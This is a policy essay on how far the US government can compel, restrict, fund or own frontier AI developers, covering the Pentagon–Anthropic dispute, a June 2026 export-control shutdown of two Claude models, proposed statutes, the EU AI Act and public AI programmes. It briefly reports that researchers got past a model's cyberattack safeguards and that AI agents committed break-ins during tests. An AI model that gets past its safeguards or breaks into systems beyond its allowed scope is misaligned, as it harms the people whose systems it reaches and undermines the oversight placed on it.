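The US government can get a company to withdraw an AI model within hours, as it did in June 2026. But existing law gives it no general power to decide what a company trains, and it would have to pay for a model it took. So it can hold developers back much more easily than it can make them build what it wants.

### What can each power compel?

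Some of the government's powers depend on the company's agreement, and some would need a law that Congress hasn't passed. The table describes American law as of December 2026.

| Power | What it can make a developer do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing agreements** | Give officials early access to a model, if the company has agreed to | The company can refuse or pull out |
| **Release rules** | Hold a model back until it passes a test | No federal law sets such a rule |
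| **Security standards** | Protect model weights and vet staff, as a condition of a contract | Companies without such a contract can ignore them |
| **Procurement terms** | Accept the government's terms or lose its business | The company can choose to lose the business |
| **Export controls** | Get a licence before giving foreigners controlled technology | It isn't clear that using a model online counts as an export |
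| **Defense Production Act** | Fill the government's orders first and hand over information | It may not cover products the company doesn't already make |
| **Emergency powers** | Stop dealings that involve foreigners | Most of them require a foreign threat or a war |

OpenAI and Anthropic have let US government scientists test their models before release since 2024. The tests give officials information but no power to block a release. The arrangement also depends on trust, since a company has less reason to invite testers in if it expects a bad result to bring a sudden ban.

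Procurement gives the government more influence, but less than its size as a customer might suggest. Vinh X. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in *Assured intelligence* that the security agencies are among the largest customers for AI, but they didn't design it, can't replicate it and can't easily give it up.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023 to make companies report on their largest training runs, but President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. The power to prioritize orders fits AI less well. Under the Act's regulations, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply, or from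 a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a version of its model without the usual restrictions is a different product, and that the restrictions are among its regular terms.

Emergency powers are broad but mostly concern foreign dealings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, though not the exchange of "informational materials". A 1934 law lets the president take over or close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested whether that law covers AI data centres.

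### Authority from Congress, and payment

The Supreme Court has limited how far a president can go beyond these laws. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production for the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided. An order to seize an AI company or take charge of its training runs would probably fail for the same reason unless a statute authorized it.

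Even if a statute let the US government take private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation". Ordinary regulation usually doesn't count as a taking. The government could therefore ban the sale of a dangerous model at little direct cost to itself, but it would probably have to pay if it took the model for its own use. Model weights are trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. In the same case, it found no taking where a company had handed over its data knowing how the government might use it, so a law that set its conditions early would be legally safer than a sudden seizure.

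Buying control of a developer could be enormously expensive. Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. The government would owe much less if it took only a copy of one model and the company kept its own, but nobody knows how a court would price the copy. The cost of buying control is one reason governments look for other ways to get it.

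### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gain control of AI laboratories gradually, choosing the measures that addressed each security concern with the least disruption. A government could begin with testing, then add security rules and staff vetting, then restrict who may use a model.

This describes 2026 better than a new Manhattan Project does. Within a few months the US government rewrote its AI contracts, set up a system for early access to models, restricted two models by letter, and began to discuss owning shares. But officials lifted the restrictions on those two models after less than three weeks, and a judge struck down one of the government's measures.

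Soft nationalization also has a political weakness. Congress would have to vote on an open takeover, and the public would hear the arguments. A series of smaller measures could give the government similar control without anyone having to justify their combined effect.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much the government could influence a developer by threatening to stop buying from it. The US armed forces had been using Anthropic's model Claude, including in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to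 put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two penalties, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon would either drop the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to military needs. If Claude was too risky for the Pentagon to use, it is hard to see why the Pentagon should force Anthropic to supply it.

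Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. R Street noted that the government had never before given this label to an American company. Because Hegseth didn't use the Defense Production Act, no court has had to decide whether the Act lets the government force a developer to change a model. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) had warned that using it could start a "massive legal fight".

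The part of the order that would have hurt Anthropic most failed early. It would have barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, which could have cut off much of its income because many of its customers also work for the military. Hegseth had announced the ban in a social media post, and on 24 March a government lawyer conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported.

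The government relied on two different laws for the label itself, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and they disagreed.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
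- In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry about AI models shutting down in the middle of a military operation.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but it doesn't restore the wider bans. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear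 the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept the two restrictions. The Pentagon could punish the company and look for other suppliers, but it couldn't get the product it had asked for. A smaller company, or one more dependent on military contracts, might well have given in.

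### The June 2026 shutdown

In June the government turned from the models it bought to the models companies could offer anyone else, starting with a voluntary scheme. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

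The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, but the White House postponed the signing because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still saw the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

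The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, set policy on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Agencies were to adopt the best commercial models quickly and buy from several suppliers. Their contracts had to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces relied on, or alter it significantly, without government approval. Agencies would end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies, though they could grant exceptions lasting up to a year. The memorandum also offered willing companies help with protecting data centres, vetting staff and stopping rivals from copying their models.

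The contract terms closely match the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. They give the government something like an owner's assurance that it can use what it buys, without holding any shares, but only if a company agrees to sell on those terms.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* cites an Axios report that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

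Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

#### The two sides' accounts

The government acted after a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, reports that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly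 used export controls after he refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of discussion. A person close to Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had no earlier notice of a national security threat.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and the results minor. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

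Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could reproduce Fable 5's results from Amazon's report. If that is right, the shutdown did very little to keep those capabilities from anyone. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the Amazon researchers had found.

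Brown also points out that the order left Americans free to use the model, which is odd if it was really a cyberweapon. The most likely explanation is that officials had no suitable law for recalling a dangerous model, so they used one about foreigners.

#### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 American companies and other organisations got access. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to the public.

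The same day, OpenAI said it would first release its new model GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The administration had requested this. No order required it, but what had happened to Anthropic gave OpenAI strong reason to comply.

The government dropped the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

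So the government got several things that a part-owner might have asked for, in 18 days and without buying any shares. But the order also harmed the public. It reached people it wasn't aimed at, including Americans, and for two weeks it cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws. It alarmed American allies too, and several European politicians took it as a reason to build AI that Washington couldn't switch off.

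### Did the law allow it?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly often sends such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but no earlier one had been nearly so broad.

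The main legal question is whether someone who prompts a model and reads the answer has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control.

1. Model weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any of its customers.
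2. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make something that is already under control, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking all use.
3. Access to the running model is what the order actually covered. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

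Rozenshtein calls the government's authority at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more doubtful. The department had cited a rule about military intelligence users in a specific group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Its past guidance also treated the possibility of accessing a technology as different from releasing it. The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

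A user of the models filed a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls. The Supreme Court acted fast to stop Truman's steel seizure and still took eight weeks, and Judge Lin took four to block the first measures against Anthropic. An order that lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before any judge rules on it, so even a legally weak power may work well as a threat.

#### Deciding case by case

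Critics objected to the process at least as much as to the result. R Street called the directive the system of mandatory approval that the 2 June order had ruled out, with even less process. The public never learned exactly what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the Commerce Department, so a company planning a release couldn't know what standard it had to meet. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the outcome as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

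Because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, people also wondered whether the directive was revenge. Hegseth publicly celebrated it. But an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level of capability, and that any future model that did would also need to go through the government. The request to OpenAI two weeks later fits that explanation. Without a published test, though, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was about security or politics, and officials can't prove it was fair even if it was.

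Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, points out a more basic problem with acting after release, which is that a government can't recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran on computers it could control. Controls on open-weight models are close to useless unless they come before release, and American controls wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own models.

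### Writing the powers into law

A statute could say which models the government may block, what evidence it needs, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Two days before the June directive, Amodei asked Congress for something like this. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster.

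The toughest of several proposals before Congress is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It would also have the Energy Department study ways to manage superintelligence, including nationalization. A milder bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The override matters because California and New York already have frontier AI laws.

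In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the people who test models wouldn't need a licence. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

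These proposals differ most on who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would almost certainly have lost in June, because the two sides couldn't agree that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. Putting the burden on the government would protect companies against arbitrary orders. But evaluators who can't confidently rule out misalignment, as METR couldn't in October, usually can't show that catastrophe is imminent either, so a model of unknown safety would go ahead. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer has to satisfy the testers first, so the same uncertainty could block the model, and a cautious or hostile official could block a safe one.

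A sensible law might put the burden of proof on the developer for a fixed period, say 60 days, and on the government after that. Officials would have time to investigate but couldn't block a model forever by failing to decide.

Brown doubts that any statute would keep politics out, because someone in government still has to apply it. That is a fair warning, but a written standard gives a judge something to check the decision against, and there was hardly any such standard in June.

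#### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

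The Commission can use these powers on an American laboratory without owning it or employing its staff, but only if the laboratory wants European customers, so it influences sales more than development. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. An AGI that a company kept for its own research, or that a government kept for its army, could fall largely outside the Act.

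The EU's powers may soon face an early test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over break-ins their AI agents committed during tests. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's powers wouldn't apply to some of the most worrying incidents of the year.

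### When is guidance enough?

A good statute can give a government nearly as much power to stop or delay a developer's work as ownership would. The government could block a release, require a pause in training, or demand that a company protect its model weights. The law would have to cover models that companies use only internally, which most existing powers don't. Whichever agency enforces it would also need inspectors who understand what they are looking at, and buying a company wouldn't supply them either.

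Using a model on the government's own terms is harder, and the government's success depends on competition among developers. The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies made models nearly as good. If one company reached AGI a year before the rest, threatening to buy elsewhere would give the government little leverage. It would then need a law that let it take a copy of the model and pay for it. That law, together with a power to start and stop training, would make the project state-led under the IAPS test.

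Guidance works worst when a government wants difficult, creative work from a company that doesn't want to do it. An official can forbid a training run, but can't order a company to make a breakthrough in safety research. An owner could change the company's priorities and replace its managers, but the researchers could still resign. Offering to pay for the work may be more effective than guidance or ownership.

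Severe restrictions also discourage the private investment that lets a government steer AI development cheaply. When the June directive came out, Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argued that applying it to every laboratory would make frontier AI unprofitable, and perhaps impossible to develop legally, because so many of the researchers are foreign. Companies can stay in business if a government asks for early access or a month's delay. But if it allowed only a few approved customers to use each new model for years, investors would have much less reason to fund the next one, and the government would have to fund the work itself or accept slower progress.

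## What does public money for AGI development buy?

Public money probably can't make AGI arrive much sooner in the United States, because companies already invest far more in AI than the government does. It can buy things that customers won't pay for, such as safety research, open scientific tools, and a model that no foreign company or government can withdraw. Several smaller countries have paid for their own models, but these trail the best ones.

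### What each kind of support rewards

A grant pays for effort, so the recipient keeps the money even if the research fails. This makes grants suit work that nobody could sell, such as studying whether a model hides its goals. But researchers have a reason to propose whatever the agency likes to fund, and a company may take a grant for something it would have done anyway.

Governments can give researchers computing time instead of cash. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to chips, data and models. The task force that designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Schemes like this usually divide their chips among many applicants, so they support many small experiments but rarely a very large training run.

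Governments also own things that companies can't easily buy. National laboratories have decades of data from nuclear and materials experiments, and in 2025 the US Energy Department picked four of its sites for private AI data centres. Providing land and power connections costs the government little, but it mostly benefits companies big enough to build there. Leases give officials some influence because they can require good security. Government data may encourage developers to work on public problems, though a model trained on medical or secret records could leak them.

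An advance purchase pays for a result, at a price agreed before the product exists. A prize also pays for a result, but the winner usually keeps what it made. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford team won $2 million. Anyone could see who had finished, and universities could afford to enter. But a contest to build AGI would cost billions to enter, and a prize for finishing first would reward entrants for taking less care.

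The riskier a project is, the bigger the reward for success must be. If a product costs K to develop and works with probability p, a company that cares about its average return will try only if success pays more than K/p. For a vaccine that costs $1 billion to develop and has a 40% chance of working, the reward must exceed $2.5 billion. A grant covering half the cost lowers that to $1.25 billion, but the government then pays for failures too. For a $100 billion AGI project with a 10% chance, success would have to pay more than $1 trillion. Companies invest anyway, partly because they can sell models that fall well short of AGI.

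### How Operation Warp Speed worked

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines to the public by January 2021. A company normally waits for trial results before manufacturing a vaccine on a large scale, because a failure would make the investment worthless. Warp Speed took on enough of the risk for companies to run trials and start manufacturing at the same time. It backed six vaccine candidates that used three technologies, so that one scientific failure wouldn't end the programme.

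The contracts divided the risk in different ways. Pfizer took no American development money. In July 2020 it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna got nearly $1 billion for development and trials, then an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020. Sanofi and GSK had a deal worth up to $2.1 billion, but American regulators never authorised their vaccine.

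Officials had to define success, but they didn't need to know which technology would work. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration said a vaccine had to be at least 50% effective compared with a placebo. Pfizer tested its vaccine against that standard in a trial of more than 40,000 people, and after that the government only had to count the doses.

### Why AGI is harder to order

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed a similar program for AI. The government would set tests for a system able to speed up AI research tenfold, fund a few ambitious projects, and coordinate computing power and security. Laye was "certain" that this would produce such a system within a year. The government didn't adopt his plan, so his prediction is untested.

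A tenfold speed-up is more specific than "AGI", but it would still be hard to write into a contract. Much of the evidence in METR's October assessment of research speed-ups at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. If a payment of $50 billion depended on whether the speed-up was eightfold or tenfold, the government and the developer would probably end up in court. Standard tests wouldn't settle the matter either, because developers can train their models to pass them.

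A vaccine order also specifies what the buyer will get. A government that ordered AGI might receive a copy of the weights, or only the right to use a model on the company's computers. It would need enough chips to run the model, regular updates, and an agreement on what it could use the model for. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses. There is also no equivalent yet of a clinical trial that could show an AGI to be safe.

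Warp Speed also got companies to build before they knew what they would be able to sell, which AI companies are already doing at enormous expense. Promising them a large sum for getting to AGI first might mainly make them hurry. Advance purchase seems more useful for things they would otherwise neglect. A government could order a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign spies, and hire people to try to break in before it paid. It could also reserve a share of a company's computing power for emergencies.

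### How much money would it take?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) compares spending on AI with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The table gives its figures for both projects, scaled to the size of the US economy in 2025, alongside recent spending.

| | Yearly spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project, peak year** | $122 billion | 0.4% |
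| **NASA during Apollo, peak year** | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| **All federal research and development, mid-2020s** | About $200 billion | Between 0.6% and 0.7% |
| **Four biggest American cloud companies, 2026 plans** | $650 billion | About 2% |

The companies' total includes data centres abroad and ordinary cloud services, so not all of it goes to AI, let alone AGI. But the federal total is also broad, covering everything from cancer drugs to fighter jets. The Energy Department's Office of Science gets about $8 billion a year, and the National Science Foundation about $9 billion. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. That would have been a huge increase, but $32 billion is only about 5% of what the four companies planned to invest.

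A government could do much more if it spent on the scale of Apollo. In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run the United States could manage if it spent that much and pooled private companies' chips. They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware whose performance per dollar rose 30% a year. Running all those chips for 100 days would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, 500 times the largest then known. The data centre would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought new gas power plants could supply it.

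Part of this estimate is out of date. Private investment in 2026 is more than two and a half times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed, though several companies share it and use many of their chips to serve customers. The government also hasn't begun such a project, and one that started now would have a year to reach the target instead of two and a half. They also warned that very large runs need a series of smaller trial runs first, and money can't speed those up much.

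Actual training runs still seem far smaller. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, less than 1% of Berg and Ho's figure. If companies are building better models with far less computing than the hardware allows, a government may need to buy other things more than hardware.

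### Money without the methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Berg and Ho's national project would have enough computing power for 2,000 times that many in a single training run.

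The way a company trains a model can matter more than the size of pretraining, the first training stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. After pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model. But o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored 149 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The test conditions differed slightly, so the exact gap is uncertain.

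Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figure covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones could have used more. The cost of training a finished model also does not include all the failed experiments behind it. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

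A government with plenty of money could still waste most of it. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A state project using two-year-old methods would then need nine times the leader's computing power to match it. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American companies' chips would give a single project four to five times the computing power of the largest company project, which wouldn't be enough to close that gap.

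The government couldn't read about the best methods, because companies keep them secret. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If the company is right, even leading companies don't know all of their rivals' methods.

Discovering the methods independently takes a lot of chips as well as good researchers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help very little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A public laboratory with only a few thousand chips might test that technique and reasonably decide it wasn't worth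 using.

Governments can partly make up for not knowing companies' secret methods by starting from an open-weight model and the research released with it, which would leave them months behind rather than years. They could also hire researchers from the companies, at salaries few civil services would allow, or pay a company to build a model for them. Paying a company is the quickest way for a state to benefit from the secret methods, but the state wouldn't necessarily learn what they are.

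### What has the Genesis Mission bought?

The largest American programme so far, the Genesis Mission, is for using AI in science, not for building AGI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. It aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department is building a platform to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities and data with AI systems. It also began a programme of open models in August 2026, according to its web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated).

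By July federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and the department had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The four big cloud companies invest that much in about three days. Most of the awards are small by the standards of AI companies. The department announced twelve in October that totaled $159 million, or about $13 million each. They fund projects including a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators.

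The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects that apply AI to particular scientific problems. It calls this AI "Super Intelligence", which could wrongly suggest that the government is funding a race to superintelligence.

In the Genesis Mission, companies are also sponsoring the government. In October, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the programme's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Scientists get good models without the state having to build them, but the programme becomes dependent on its donors. Its funding may also come at the expense of other research, though Darío Gil, who runs the programme, has disputed reports that his office diverted research funds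 to it.

It is too early to tell whether Genesis will double scientific productivity. Its first projects are only months old, and productivity is hard to measure.

### What have other countries built?

South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all paid for general-purpose language models, in quite different ways.

| Country | Public cost | What it built | Distance from the frontier |
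|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | About 530 billion won ($390 million) planned | Large open-weight models by several companies, including LG's K-EXAONE with 236 billion parameters | K-EXAONE ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models in January 2026 |
| **Switzerland** | 20 million francs for the wider research programme, plus time on a supercomputer that cost about 100 million | Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters | Over a year: in September 2025 it was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3 from 2024 |
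| **United Arab Emirates** | No published total; perhaps $14 million to train Falcon 180B | Falcon 180B in 2023, and K2 Think in 2025 | Falcon 180B fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, six months after GPT-4 came out |

South Korea's science ministry runs a contest to develop AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to receive chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, including the internet company Naver, which had used part of a Chinese model. Requiring companies to build the whole model themselves forces them to learn how, but it also makes them spend money on parts they could download.

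Switzerland aimed for openness. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus's training data and methods as well as its weights. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is around a sixteenth of Kaplan's 10²⁶. Apertus also lacked the extensive reinforcement learning behind the best reasoning models.

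The Emirates came closest to the frontier, but only briefly. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B using about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. In 2023 that was enough to produce one of the world's best open models. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller. K2 Think, from a state-backed university and the Abu Dhabi company G42, was good at mathematics, but its developers started from an Alibaba model.

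### Is a public model worth having if it isn't the best?

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to fund and run some models themselves. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues that officials learn things from building AI that they can't learn from regulating it. Scientists could also study a public model in much more detail than a company would allow. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues on national security grounds that a government with its own models wouldn't depend on what private owners wanted.

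Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers, calls the idea of the state matching the largest AI companies "not tractable, full stop" in his notes on the Vanderbilt paper. Good AI researchers are expensive, and many would leave for better pay. He points out that even the Energy Department's successful supercomputing programme relies heavily on contractors.

Lockwood is probably right about matching the leading companies. Vincent and colleagues partly agree, warning that people won't use a public model unless it's competitive. But they think an uncompetitive one could still be useful for research and for building expertise in government. With Apertus, for example, researchers can trace how the training data affected the model, which they can't do with Claude or GPT.

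The argument about independence also looks stronger than when Lockwood wrote. He doubted that a big technology company would ever withhold an important product over a disagreement with the government, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came fairly close to that. The June shutdown gave other countries even more reason to worry.

Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper than building one, but this works only while developers keep releasing good ones, and China's proposed export controls could hold back some of the best. If releases stopped, a country that had kept a small team working on models could continue improving the ones it already had. The team might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which many governments can afford, but it would be unlikely to build AGI first.

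## What would government ownership of AI companies change?

Owning shares in AI companies would give a government part of their profits, but not necessarily much say in what they build. Its influence would depend on how many shares it held and what rights came with them. Ownership would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies less strictly.

### What does a share bring?

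A shareholder can get income, information, votes and sometimes a veto. The table compares three stakes the government could hold in a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion that pays $10 billion a year in dividends and gives each ordinary share one vote.

| | 5% of ordinary shares | 50% of ordinary shares | One special share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | $500 million a year | $5 billion a year | None |
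| **Information** | Mostly published accounts | Internal papers, through its directors | Whatever the terms specify |
| **Votes** | 5% | 50%, and probably about half the board | None, or only on listed matters |
| **Veto** | None | Anything that needs a majority | Listed decisions, such as a sale of the company |

The income from government-owned shares depends on the company paying dividends. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026) points out that AI companies typically don't, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have only about half of them left after 14 years.

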